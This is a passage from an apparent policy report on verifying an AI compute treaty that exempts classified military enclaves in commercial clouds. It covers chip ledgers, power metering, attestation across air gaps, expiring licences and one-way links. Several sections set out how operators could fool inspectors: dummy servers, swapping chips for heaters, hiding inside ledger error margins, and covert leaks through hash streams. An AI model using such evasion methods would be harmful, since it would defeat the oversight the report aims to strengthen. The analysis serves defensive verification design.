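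Even that test would need updating as machines change status. Livermore was installing a dedicated AI system on a restricted network, and the system would later move to the classified network, according to the Department of Energy's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that the laboratory gained Lynx, a machine for both simulation and AI, in June 2026.

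The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies publish far less about the computers they own than the weapons laboratories do. DISA has ten data centres and a private cloud, and the National Security Agency has a large data centre in Utah, but a verifier would have no public chip counts to start from. The laboratories' computers are therefore only a lower bound on what an ownership rule would exempt.

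### How much computing the rule would hide

Amazon plans to build 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for the government, which could support roughly 29 times as many H100-equivalents as El Capitan has. If Amazon could link them all, they would perform $10^{26}$ operations in just over two days.

The gap is even wider on a world scale. Epoch AI estimates that more than 15 million H100-equivalents are in use and that five American hyperscalers controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese report on the November supercomputer rankings. El Capitan would be about 0.3% of the 15 million. If other government-owned machines are of similar size, exempting only those machines would keep nearly all AI computing under monitoring.

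Confining the exemption to government-owned machines hides very little of the world's computing, but even 0.3% is enough for a frontier training run. It would take 8,000 H100-equivalents a year to perform $10^{26}$ operations, and El Capitan has more than five times that many.

### Owned and rented machines as exempt sites

Government-owned supercomputers would be easier for a verifier to track than rented cloud regions because they stay in known buildings and grow slowly. The ten fastest were the same in November 2026 as in June, as 翁 notes, and the combined performance of all 500 ranked machines rose by only 4.4%. Only 27 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the slowdown to AI data centres, which are absorbing the new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing added worldwide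 each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

A hyperscaler can expand a classified region without announcing it publicly, either by filling an empty hall with chips it has already bought or by replacing old chips with faster ones. Its cleared engineers may also know how their colleagues train commercial models. By contrast, NNSA (2026) named the builder and chip platform of the Mission supercomputer in July, before the main machine arrived. A verifier could have added Mission to a list of exempt machines well before anyone switched it on.

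Supercomputers at weapons laboratories also have a clear purpose that predates frontier AI, so a sudden change of use would be harder to explain to the people who work there. But this advantage is fading as the laboratories add AI to their simulations. A steady power draw of 30 megawatts at Livermore could come from weapons simulation, a training run, or both.

Government-owned machines are harder to open to inspectors than rented ones. The weapons laboratories hold restricted nuclear data, which American law protects separately from other secrets, and an inspector who took a wrong turn could learn something about a warhead. A hyperscaler's Secret region poses little such risk if it has its own building. El Capitan may well be easier to count from outside than such a region, but harder to enter. If the agreement depends on inspectors checking network cables, as the narrow exemption does,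 a separate rented building would be the better exempt site.

### Contractors and the meaning of ownership

Private companies help build and run supercomputers that the government owns. A company called Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore for the government, and its board includes people from the engineering firm Bechtel, the University of California and the nuclear company BWXT (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). HPE built El Capitan with AMD's chips. Nvidia has worked with Los Alamos on processor design for more than a decade. It said it had won seven supercomputer contracts with the Energy Department, according to Tom's Hardware.

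An agency could easily use this arrangement to get around the rule. It could buy the 40,000 chips in the invented campus's Secret building, leave them in place, and pay the hyperscaler to run them, much as NNSA pays LLNS to run Livermore. The whole El Capitan machine cost about $13,500 per chip. At that price the agency would pay about $540 million, roughly half the lowest estimate of the classified orders placed under JWCC by 2025. Newer chips probably cost more, but a large intelligence agency could still afford them.

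Drafters could make this harder by requiring exempt machines to be kept in buildings that serve no commercial customers, and by banning agencies from selling or leasing them back to the supplier. An agency determined to exempt its rented computing could still meet both conditions. Each purchase would at least add chips to a list that other states could see, which is better than having a cloud region grow unannounced.

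In China, a rule based on state ownership alone would also exempt civilian computing. LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer, is in a national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen and runs scientific applications in many fields, and it would be exempt whether or not the military used it. China's largest telephone companies, which run commercial clouds, are also state-owned. Most AI computing in the United States is privately owned, so the country would hardly accept a rule that monitored Amazon while exempting China Telecom. This is another reason to require classified military or intelligence use as well as government ownership.

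### Private data centres on federal land

The federal government has begun leasing its land to companies that want to build AI data centres. In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations: the investment firm Carlyle at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre operator CyrusOne at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would finance, build and run the sites, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Energy Department has similar plans for some of its nuclear sites.

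| Site | Landlord | Developer | Planned power | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Army | Carlyle | 2.5 to 3 GW | Chosen for lease talks in March 2026; first operation planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway, Utah | Army | CyrusOne | 1 GW | Chosen for lease talks in March 2026; first operation planned for fiscal 2029 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Energy Department | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Partnership announced in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
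| Savannah River, South Carolina | NNSA | Amentum | 1 GW | Chosen for lease talks in July 2026 |

The power figures for the Army sites come from Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*. The details about Paducah come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), and those about Savannah River from World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

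Together these plans total more than 6 gigawatts, over 200 times El Capitan's power draw, but much of this capacity may never be built. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, another nuclear site, the Energy Department is not accepting the proposals it requested, Pounds reported in August in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. In April, the local electricity company told the Texas Tribune (2026) that the Army had not yet formally requested power for Fort Bliss.

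The reported funding also looks too small for the ambition. 李's *以土地换算力* summarises Financial Times reporting that puts each Army project at about $2 billion. The Paducah partners expect to spend more than $100 billion on 1.8 gigawatts, including new power plants. At that rate, $2 billion would pay for only about 36 megawatts. The Army figure may cover just a first stage or leave out the chips.

In return for its land, the Army will get a dedicated part of each data centre's computing for AI-driven weapons and decision systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). Even 1% of a 3-gigawatt site would give the Army 30 megawatts, about as much as El Capitan uses. The rest would serve commercial customers, perhaps including a frontier developer.

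The definition of ownership would then determine how much the verifier could see. The Army owns the land, while the developer runs the site and may own the chips or rent space to a hyperscaler that does. A clause exempting "government facilities" could exclude all 3 gigawatts from monitoring. A clause exempting only government-owned chips would keep the site under monitoring, including the Army's share, unless the Army bought the hardware. Drafters should choose the second wording and state that ownership of the land is irrelevant.

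Monitoring these sites would still be awkward, because a foreign inspector would have to enter a military base to check a commercial data centre. Savannah River is a worse case, since it once produced plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons and still manages nuclear materials. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres near sensitive military work for this reason. The projects have also raised security concerns at home, which Representative Veronica Escobar of El Paso included among her objections to the Fort Bliss plan in a letter to the Army Secretary (Escobar (2026), in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*).

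A separate entrance and fence would cost little if the developers planned for them now, but the sites seem more likely to mix military and commercial computing. In the long term, the Army aims to build campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data and on-site power, according to 李. Cook (2026) reported in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that the Army has also offered land at nine more bases, with proposals due by January 18, 2027. Those leases would last 25 years. The first two would last 50, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026), so the layout of these sites could outlast several versions of a treaty.

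### What the Pentagon would lose

The Pentagon rents computing for much the same reasons that companies do. A hyperscaler pays for the building and chips in advance, and the department can order more capacity in a crisis. JWCC also lets the department choose among four suppliers, which often offer the newest models on their clouds. A government-owned machine can also run a frontier model, as Venado does, but each laboratory or agency would have to negotiate for the weights and maintain the software itself.

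Under an ownership rule, the department could keep renting only if it accepted monitoring of its classified regions. The scheme from Baker and colleagues would require it to declare what its analysts ask the models. Unless verifiers had a reliable way to check such data without seeing it, the department would refuse and move its secret work to machines it owned.

For everyday use, this restriction might be affordable. The more generous estimate for GenAI.mil was about 1,500 H100-equivalents. At El Capitan's price per chip, a machine of that size would cost about $20 million, and one with 8,000 chips about $108 million. These sums leave out electricity and staff, but they are small for the Pentagon.

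The greater loss would be flexibility. In a war, commanders might suddenly want ten times as much computing to analyse drone footage or translate intercepted messages, and a hyperscaler with spare chips in a classified region could supply it within days. A department that relied on its own machines would have to buy that capacity years in advance and leave most of it idle in peacetime. The idle chips would worry a verifier, since the department could use them to train a model without disrupting other work.

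The Pentagon therefore could not have both unmonitored surge capacity and a low cap on exempt chips. It could keep secret machines large enough for daily work and accept monitoring of any extra capacity it rented in a war. El Capitan, the computer the United States uses to assess its nuclear weapons, would exceed a cap of 8,000 H100-equivalents. The United States is unlikely to shut it down or break it up, so the treaty would have to name it as an exception, and other nuclear powers would ask for exceptions of their own.

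## Counting chips and power at a provider that serves both sides

The Pentagon is unlikely to give up rented computing, so a workable agreement would probably have to allow exempt enclaves (rooms, regions or sites covered by the military exemption) inside commercial clouds. A verifier would then have to establish how many chips an enclave holds without entering it. The obvious method is to add up every chip the provider has acquired, subtract the ones inspectors count in the halls they can enter, and assume that the rest are in the closed halls. Inspectors then check whether the closed halls have the right amount of power and cooling for that many chips.

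On the example campus, the hyperscaler bought 300,000 H100-equivalents according to its records, and inspectors confirm 260,000 of them in the open halls. That leaves 40,000 for the Secret building, which should draw about 40 megawatts. If it draws 60 megawatts, either the records omit some chips or something else in the building is using a lot of power.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry tracking each chip from fabrication to destruction with the accounts nuclear inspectors keep of nuclear material, and rates the registry as feasible in the near term. Such a registry is hard to verify at a shared provider because inspectors can test most of the entries but not the most important ones.

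### Production and sales records

The count should start at the factory, because few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the fast memory those processors need. A factory could still under-report its output, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines, checking what materials the factory buys, and monitoring what leaves the site.

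Sales are harder to follow. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and resellers, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They propose tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and the receiving data centre's intake records. They rate this method as only weakly effective on its own, because companies can forge documents. It should work somewhat better on a hyperscaler, since the seller and the buyer would both have to falsify their records.

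Hyperscalers also design their own chips, which make up a large part of the total. Google's designs provide almost 4 million of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents it owns, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Sales of these chips also leave records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Google's mainly from the revenue of Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them. A verifier would need invoices for Google's chips as well as for Nvidia's, and equivalent records for the Trainium chips Amazon plans to use in its classified regions.

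Public estimates of chip ownership can't replace the invoices. Companies rarely disclose how many Nvidia chips they buy, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates relies on Nvidia's revenue, analysts' reports and the buyers' capital spending. The estimates cover whole companies, so a chip in Amazon's Top Secret region would be counted only as part of Amazon's total.

### Assigning each chip to a region

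The provider would next record each chip's serial number, type, building and arrival date. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues give states 120 days to complete a first inventory. American export rules already contain a partial model. Avellar and Grunewald explain that most exporters need not keep inventory logs, but foreign data centres that BIS has pre-approved to receive controlled chips must keep them and report twice a year. An agreement could apply the same requirements to a domestic campus.

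The ledger has to cover the whole company because its classified and commercial regions use much of the same hardware, and a newly delivered chip could go to either. Amazon's government regions are physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*, but Amazon plans to put the same two families of chips in its Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions. The table lists what the providers have published about each resource.

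| Resource | Shared or separate | Consequence for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chip types | Shared: Trainium and Nvidia chips at Amazon; Nvidia H200s in Microsoft's classified clouds | The type of chip does not show where it will go |
| Chip orders | Amazon gives one plan for three kinds of government region, with no split | Inspectors need the company's internal allocation records |
| Buildings and networks | Separate at Amazon | A closed building can have its own meter |
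| Operating staff | Separate at Microsoft's Secret regions, which cleared US citizens run | Few people can vouch for the closed count |
| Software | Similar products, but each service needs its own classified approval | No effect on the count |
| Spare parts and grid connections | Amazon's announcement gives no details | The agreement has to require disclosure |

A provider that keeps one store of spares for all its regions could send extra chips into a closed hall as replacements, so the ledger should list every spare as a working chip and record which building it went to.

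### Repairs, transfers and scrap

Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the Secret building would need about 180 replacement chips a year, and an operator who asked for 2,000 would have to explain why. The rate comes from one site and two models of chip, so the drafters should allow a higher one until they have better data.

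Failed chips would have to stay in the Secret building and keep counting towards its total. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests making the operator store old chips until they are obsolete, so inspectors might not have to watch anyone destroy them.

Chips that are not yet running create another gap. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months can pass between a delivery and the day the chips start work. Suppose the campus grew by half in a year, or 12,500 chips a month. A one-month delay would leave about 4% of its chips idle. The ledger needs a separate entry for these chips, with a deadline for installing them. Otherwise, the provider could keep explaining missing chips by saying they are still in the warehouse.

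Inspectors also have to check that the chips they count are real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already shipped, and one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

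A hyperscaler could use the same trick to hide the true size of a closed hall. It could put dummies in the open halls, let inspectors confirm all 260,000 chips there, and send the real ones to the Secret building. Random tests are a cheap defence. If 2% of the chips in the open halls were dummies, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 150 would be:

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$$

Inspectors would have to see each sampled chip running, and preferably get a signed record from it, because a sticker proves very little.

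Nothing this simple works inside the Secret building. Avellar and Grunewald suggest demanding that an owner send in particular chips within 24 to 48 hours, but an agency would refuse to let the chips leave. They also describe locating a chip by timing its replies to servers at known places, which fails here because an air-gapped chip cannot reply.

### Checking the remainder against power and cooling

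The 40 megawatts expected at the Secret building comes from the rule of thumb of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A verifier would need a better figure, based on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database multiplies the number of chips by the server power each one needs, adds 14% for other computing equipment, and then adds 20% at a hyperscaler for cooling and electrical losses. An illustration in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 1,500 watts per H100 before that last step. If the Secret building held 40,000 actual H100s, its full load would be:

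$$40{,}000 \times 1.5\ \text{kW} \times 1.2 = 72\ \text{MW}$$

Newer chips do more work per watt, so 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent is still a fair average for a mixed stock. An actual H100 needs more, about 1.8 kilowatts. If the ledger listed 40,000 H100s and the building never drew more than 40 megawatts, it could run only about 22,000 of them at once, and the other 18,000 would be idle or somewhere else.

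Another state might try to make this check by satellite, without anyone's permission. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power from the size and number of its cooling units, and expects to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. For a 40-megawatt building, that means a range of 29 to 56 megawatts. The upper end would allow 16,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, twice the number that could perform $10^{26}$ operations in a year. Amazon's standard buildings are even harder to assess, because they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, and Epoch AI's model does not cover them. If Amazon uses similar buildings for its classified regions, satellite images will be poor evidence of what they contain.

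An electricity meter would be far more precise, but its precision depends on where it is installed. If inspectors measured all 300 megawatts at the campus's single grid connection and subtracted the open halls' use, a 1% error in the total would be 3 megawatts, enough to run 3,000 chips. The same 1% error in a meter on the Secret building's own supply would amount to only 400 chips. A low reading may only mean that few chips were running that day, so the verifier should also have the supply cables and transformers checked. Their size limits how many chips can run at once.

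The building could also get power from backup diesel generators, and operators often buy enough of them to carry the full load. Running them for weeks would take a lot of fuel, so inspectors could watch deliveries. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records to find hidden data centres. The same records could show how many chillers and generators the provider had bought for the Secret building.

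The operator could cheat by moving 10,000 chips from the Secret building to an undeclared site and running electric heaters in their place. The ledger would still list 40,000 chips, and the meter would still read 40 megawatts. To catch this, inspectors would have to watch the doors and check anything leaving that was large enough to hold a server. An agency might accept these checks more readily than an inspection inside the building, provided that inspectors could tell a server from a box of documents without opening either.

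### What a 2% error means

Even an honest ledger will contain mistakes, and a cheat can hide inside whatever margin the verifier allows. On the campus, a 2% error is 6,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would need well over a year to perform $10^{26}$ operations:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 480\ \text{days}$$

That is probably tolerable, but if a company orders chips centrally and allocates them later, the error applies to all the chips it owns. The table compares the campus with Google's estimated stock and with the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide, treated as H100-equivalents.

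| Ledger | H100-equivalents | 2% error | Time to perform $10^{26}$ operations | Error that would hide 8,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example campus | 300,000 | 6,000 | 480 days | 2.7% |
| Google | 5 million | 100,000 | 29 days | 0.16% |
| World | 20.2 million | 404,000 | 7 days | 0.04% |

The last column shows how accurate each ledger must be to ensure that the missing chips couldn't perform $10^{26}$ operations within a year. A company of Google's size could lose track of no more than about one chip in 600. Scattered clerical errors are less worrying than these times suggest, because someone would have to gather the missing chips and link them before training anything. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that training spread over many sites is less efficient, so it needs more hardware and is harder to hide from a registry.

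The times could also be too long, because they are based on $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast, so the 480 days could become 240. The agreement would have to specify which arithmetic to use in counting H100-equivalents. A chip that matched an H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would count as one H100-equivalent under the draft from Scher and colleagues and as half of one in Epoch AI's figures.

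### How many of the world's chips outsiders have found

Epoch AI's counts suggest how far a verifier could get with public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

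Locating the chips is harder. They report that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing 15% of the total. That figure seems to date from the launch of Epoch AI's database, which then covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of some 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. A small research group has found perhaps half the world's AI computing from satellite images, permits and company statements, so an international body with legal powers should be able to find more.

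The remaining sites will be disproportionately small. Satellites may miss those below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is trying to conceal it.

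These totals give almost no information about how a provider's computing is split between classified and commercial use. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, and often cannot tell who is using a data centre even after a full analysis. A rival government could know to within a few percent how many chips a hyperscaler owned and still have no idea how many of them were in the company's Secret regions.

### When the number of chips is secret

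An intelligence agency could reasonably object that its chip count is secret. The count shows roughly how much intercepted material the agency can process, and a sudden increase might reveal that it is preparing for something. A verifier with exact figures for the chips bought and the chips in the open halls could also calculate the secret count by subtraction, whether or not the agency agreed to disclose it.

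The parties could keep the exact figures confidential between governments. Scher and colleagues cite the START I nuclear treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged classified data. Confidentiality would hide the count from the public and third countries, but not from the other party, which is usually the one the agency is worried about.

Declaring a range would reveal less than an exact count. The agency might declare that the Secret building holds between 30,000 and 50,000 chips. That range is only slightly narrower than a satellite estimate, so a capable rival would learn little. But the verifier would be less certain how much computing the building could do, since the 20,000 chips between the two ends of the range could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 145 days. The provider would also have to round its purchase records, or the verifier could use them to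 work out the exact number.

Declaring one total for several sites would hide how the agency divides its computing among them. Amazon has already published a similar total of nearly 1.3 gigawatts for all its planned government capacity. A verifier could compare such a total with the combined readings of the sites' meters. But a total of 40,000 chips could mean four clusters of 10,000 or one of 40,000, and the single cluster is much better suited to a frontier training run. Each site would therefore also need its own upper limit.

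The most practical solution is a cap, with the agency promising that the Secret building holds no more than 40,000 H100-equivalents and the verifier making sure that its power supply could not run many more. Nobody outside would learn whether the building was full or half empty. The power supply alone would not enforce the cap for long, because chips keep getting more efficient, by about 1.6 times a year according to Scher and Thiergart. If that continued for two years and the agency then replaced all its chips, the same 40 megawatts could support more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. The provider would therefore still have to give the verifier the type of every chip that entered the building, even if it reported the numbers only as a range.

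Counting chips and measuring power doesn't show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use power data to tell different kinds of work apart when a state is trying to disguise them. The chip count is still useful because it determines how often a verifier needs to check for signs of training. With 40,000 chips at 40% utilisation, the Secret building would need 72 days to perform $10^{26}$ operations. If it secretly held 80,000 chips, it would need 36 days, and a verifier who checked every two months could miss the whole run.

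## Getting technical evidence out of air-gapped regions

A verifier needs evidence from inside a classified region to find out what its chips are doing, but the air gap exists to keep information in. Recent AI chips can already produce an attestation, a signed statement about their identity and software. Researchers have designed ways to get such statements, or short summaries of them, out of a closed building. Some of the parts for such a system can be bought, but nobody has built a complete one.

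### How a chip proves what software it loaded

Nvidia presents attestation mainly as a way to protect AI models. In its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a developer delivers an encrypted model to a customer's data centre, and a key server releases the decryption key only after the machine has proved that it is running approved software on approved hardware. A treaty verifier would want the same proof to confirm that the machine is running what the state declared.

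The proof relies on a private signing key that Nvidia burns into each chip at the factory. Software, firmware and the host computer never have access to this key, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The system later computes hashes of the chip's firmware and drivers, which are the same kind of fingerprint that could identify a model's weights file. The verifier sends the chip a random number, called a nonce, and the chip signs a reply containing the hashes and the nonce. Because the verifier uses each nonce only once, the operator cannot pass off an old reply as a new one.

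The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for its genuine firmware and drivers. It also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, as the company might after discovering a security failure. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* lists the reference values and the revocation check among its cloud services, so both normally need an internet connection.

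| Step | Normal need for a network | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | None | None |
| Measurement | None | None |
| Challenge | To reach the chip from outside | Only a verifier inside the building can send one |
| Signed reply | To reach a verifier outside | The reply stays in the building |
| Reference values | To fetch them from Nvidia | Someone must carry in a copy and update it for each new driver |
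| Revocation check | To ask Nvidia | The operator must rely on a copy that goes out of date |

Nvidia's "local verifier" still depends on Nvidia's cloud, so it does not solve this problem. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the customer's machine makes the comparison but gets the reference values and certificate status from that cloud. Intel's attestation service can use a local verifier for Nvidia chips, and Intel describes the same dependence there.

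Both problems have workarounds. Operators can load reference values from a local disk, as Nvidia's *Configuration Guide* explains. Nvidia also offers Trust Outpost, a program that keeps reference values and revocation data on site, and Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it, but Nvidia's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* shows that it is a finished product with installation packages. A Secret region could therefore run the whole procedure internally, as long as someone brought in updates. If a courier brought them once a month, a chip might keep passing for up to a month after Nvidia revoked its certificate.

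Even a perfect attestation covers less than a treaty needs. Nvidia describes the check as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it shows what software a machine loaded but not what the machine did afterwards. Standard AI software can both train and run models, so knowing which package a machine loaded may not reveal which it is doing. A verifier would prefer the agency to use a narrower package that could only answer queries. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes a precedent, a configuration that gives administrators no remote login or command shell, which would make it hard for them to add a training program after the check. An agency that wanted to fine-tune models would need a second approved package and a fixed number of chips to run it on.

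Trust is a harder problem than software. Nvidia installs the keys, publishes the reference values and runs the certificate service, so a Chinese verifier would depend on an American company for evidence about American intelligence computers. Outsiders also have trouble checking the system themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how it works from scattered sources because public specifications are lacking. Physical access to the hardware also weakens current attestation, and the operator of a classified region has unlimited physical access.

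### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Members of Congress want a simpler kind of evidence, the location of each exported chip. Their Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from moving advanced chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among several methods, including on-site audits and "pings", signals that reveal a chip's location.

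The chip industry has disagreed about whether this is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so because he cosponsored the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

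In early December, Congress was still deciding whether to include the measure in the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, had just backed adding a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

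The Act would do little to help a verifier of classified regions. It covers chips that companies export or move between foreign countries, so it would not cover chips in a Secret region in the United States. Even if it did, a ping could not cross the air gap. The Act could help indirectly if Nvidia found it easier to build a location feature into every chip than only into exported ones.

Rehman, who has no legal training, criticizes the bill for allowing "periodic" audits, because an operator who knows the date of an audit can move things before the auditors arrive. Treaty drafters should require inspections of an exempt enclave to come at random or at very short notice.

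### Designs that need no live connection

The table lists the main ways to get evidence from a region with no outside connection, starting with those that require the least from the building.

| Design | What leaves the building | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's server inside the enclave | A pass or fail | Offline attestation software for Nvidia chips |
| Licences that expire | Nothing | A proposal on paper |
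| One-way link | Hashes | The optical parts |
| Records sealed now and opened later | Hashes | The cryptography and the storage |
| Network taps | Hashes | Commercial taps for other uses; a software simulation of the AI version |
| Power sensors | Energy totals | Meters, but no reliable way to match readings to AI work |
| Jointly trusted room | A pass or fail | Systems for checking nuclear warheads; none for AI |

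### A verifier's server inside the enclave

Inspectors could bring in a server loaded with the reference values, the revocation data and the serial numbers from the chip ledger. At random times, the server would pick some chips, challenge them over the building's internal network and check their replies locally. Once a month it would display either "pass" or "fail", which a member of the agency's staff could read out over the telephone.

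The main drawback would be lost speed, because Nvidia's procedure runs the chips in a protected mode that encrypts data as it moves. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance in this mode. In its own benchmark of a large Qwen model on Blackwell Ultra chips, throughput fell by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the load. A 7.5% loss would be equivalent to losing 3,000 of the 40,000 chips in the example campus's Secret building.

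The server could also help show that the chips are still there. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes memory challenges, in which a verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for small pieces of it. Reading from a server's own memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching the same data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. If an operator had swapped the chips for electric heaters to fool the power meter, the machine could not return the data in time. Filling the memory also erases anything the operator had hidden there. The process takes a group of servers out of use for tens of minutes, or for hours if it includes their disks. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on a network can tell one server's memory from another's, so this part still needs research.

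Neither side would fully trust the server. The agency would suspect that it recorded secrets and would probably refuse to let it leave the building again. The verifier would wonder whether the operator had tampered with it between inspections. A monthly "fail" result also would not show whether someone had trained a forbidden model or forgotten to update a driver.

### Licences that expire unless someone renews them

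Under an offline licence scheme, a chip would work at full speed only while it held a current licence. The verifier would sign a licence with an expiry date for each chip's serial number, and a courier would carry the file into the building. The chips would check the signatures without a network. If the operator refused an inspection, the verifier would send no more licences, and the chips would slow down or stop when their current ones expired.

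This arrangement suits an air gap unusually well because information only has to go in. The file would also be small, at 8 megabytes for 40,000 licences of 200 bytes each.

The choice of expiry date determines how much the operator could do after a refusal. With a 30-day licence, the Secret building could still perform about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, four times the EU's threshold. A weekly licence would hold it just under the threshold:

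$$4 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 604{,}800 \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

Nvidia's key server already withholds a model from a machine that fails its checks. Making the chip itself stop working would need new firmware and probably new hardware, with a clock or counter that the operator could not turn back. This would not affect chips already on site.

A licence also doesn't show what a chip is doing, and it lets a foreign government switch off intelligence computers during a crisis. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification method that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. Another safeguard would be to leave a sealed packet of emergency licences in the building. The agency could open it at any time, but inspectors would see the broken seal on their next visit. Even with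 these safeguards, armed forces would be more likely to reject licensing than any other design here.

### One-way links and the size of the leak

A monthly result is too slow for a region that could finish a frontier training run in 72 days and might start one the day after a check. A one-way link would let evidence out continuously. The simplest kind is an optical fibre with a laser at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. Governments already use such links to bring data into secret networks. A treaty would need one that sends data out, and the agency's security officers would object to that much more strongly.

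Cankaya's design answers the objection by letting each side check the other. A device that the verifier trusts sends hashes down the fibre. A splitter, which is little more than two strands of glass fused together, gives the operator a copy. The operator recomputes each hash from its own records to confirm that the device is sending nothing else. The operator's equipment then re-sends the hashes at fixed times, so the device cannot signal through tiny delays. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator passed everything on unchanged. Both sides can inspect the splitters under a microscope, so neither has to trust a chip that the other made.

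How much could leak if these precautions failed? Suppose each of the 40,000 chips sent a 32-byte hash of its activity record every minute:

$$40{,}000 \times 32\ \text{bytes} \times 1{,}440\ \text{minutes} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes per day}$$

That is 1.8 gigabytes a day. A genuine hash does not reveal the record behind it, provided the operator adds random data to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, a verifier could guess a short record such as "chip idle", hash the guess and see whether it matched. But encrypted stolen data looks just like a string of hashes, so a compromised device could send out about 900,000 two-kilobyte intelligence reports a day. The stream would also show exactly how many chips the region had and when each one stopped working, which would defeat the purpose of declaring only a cap.

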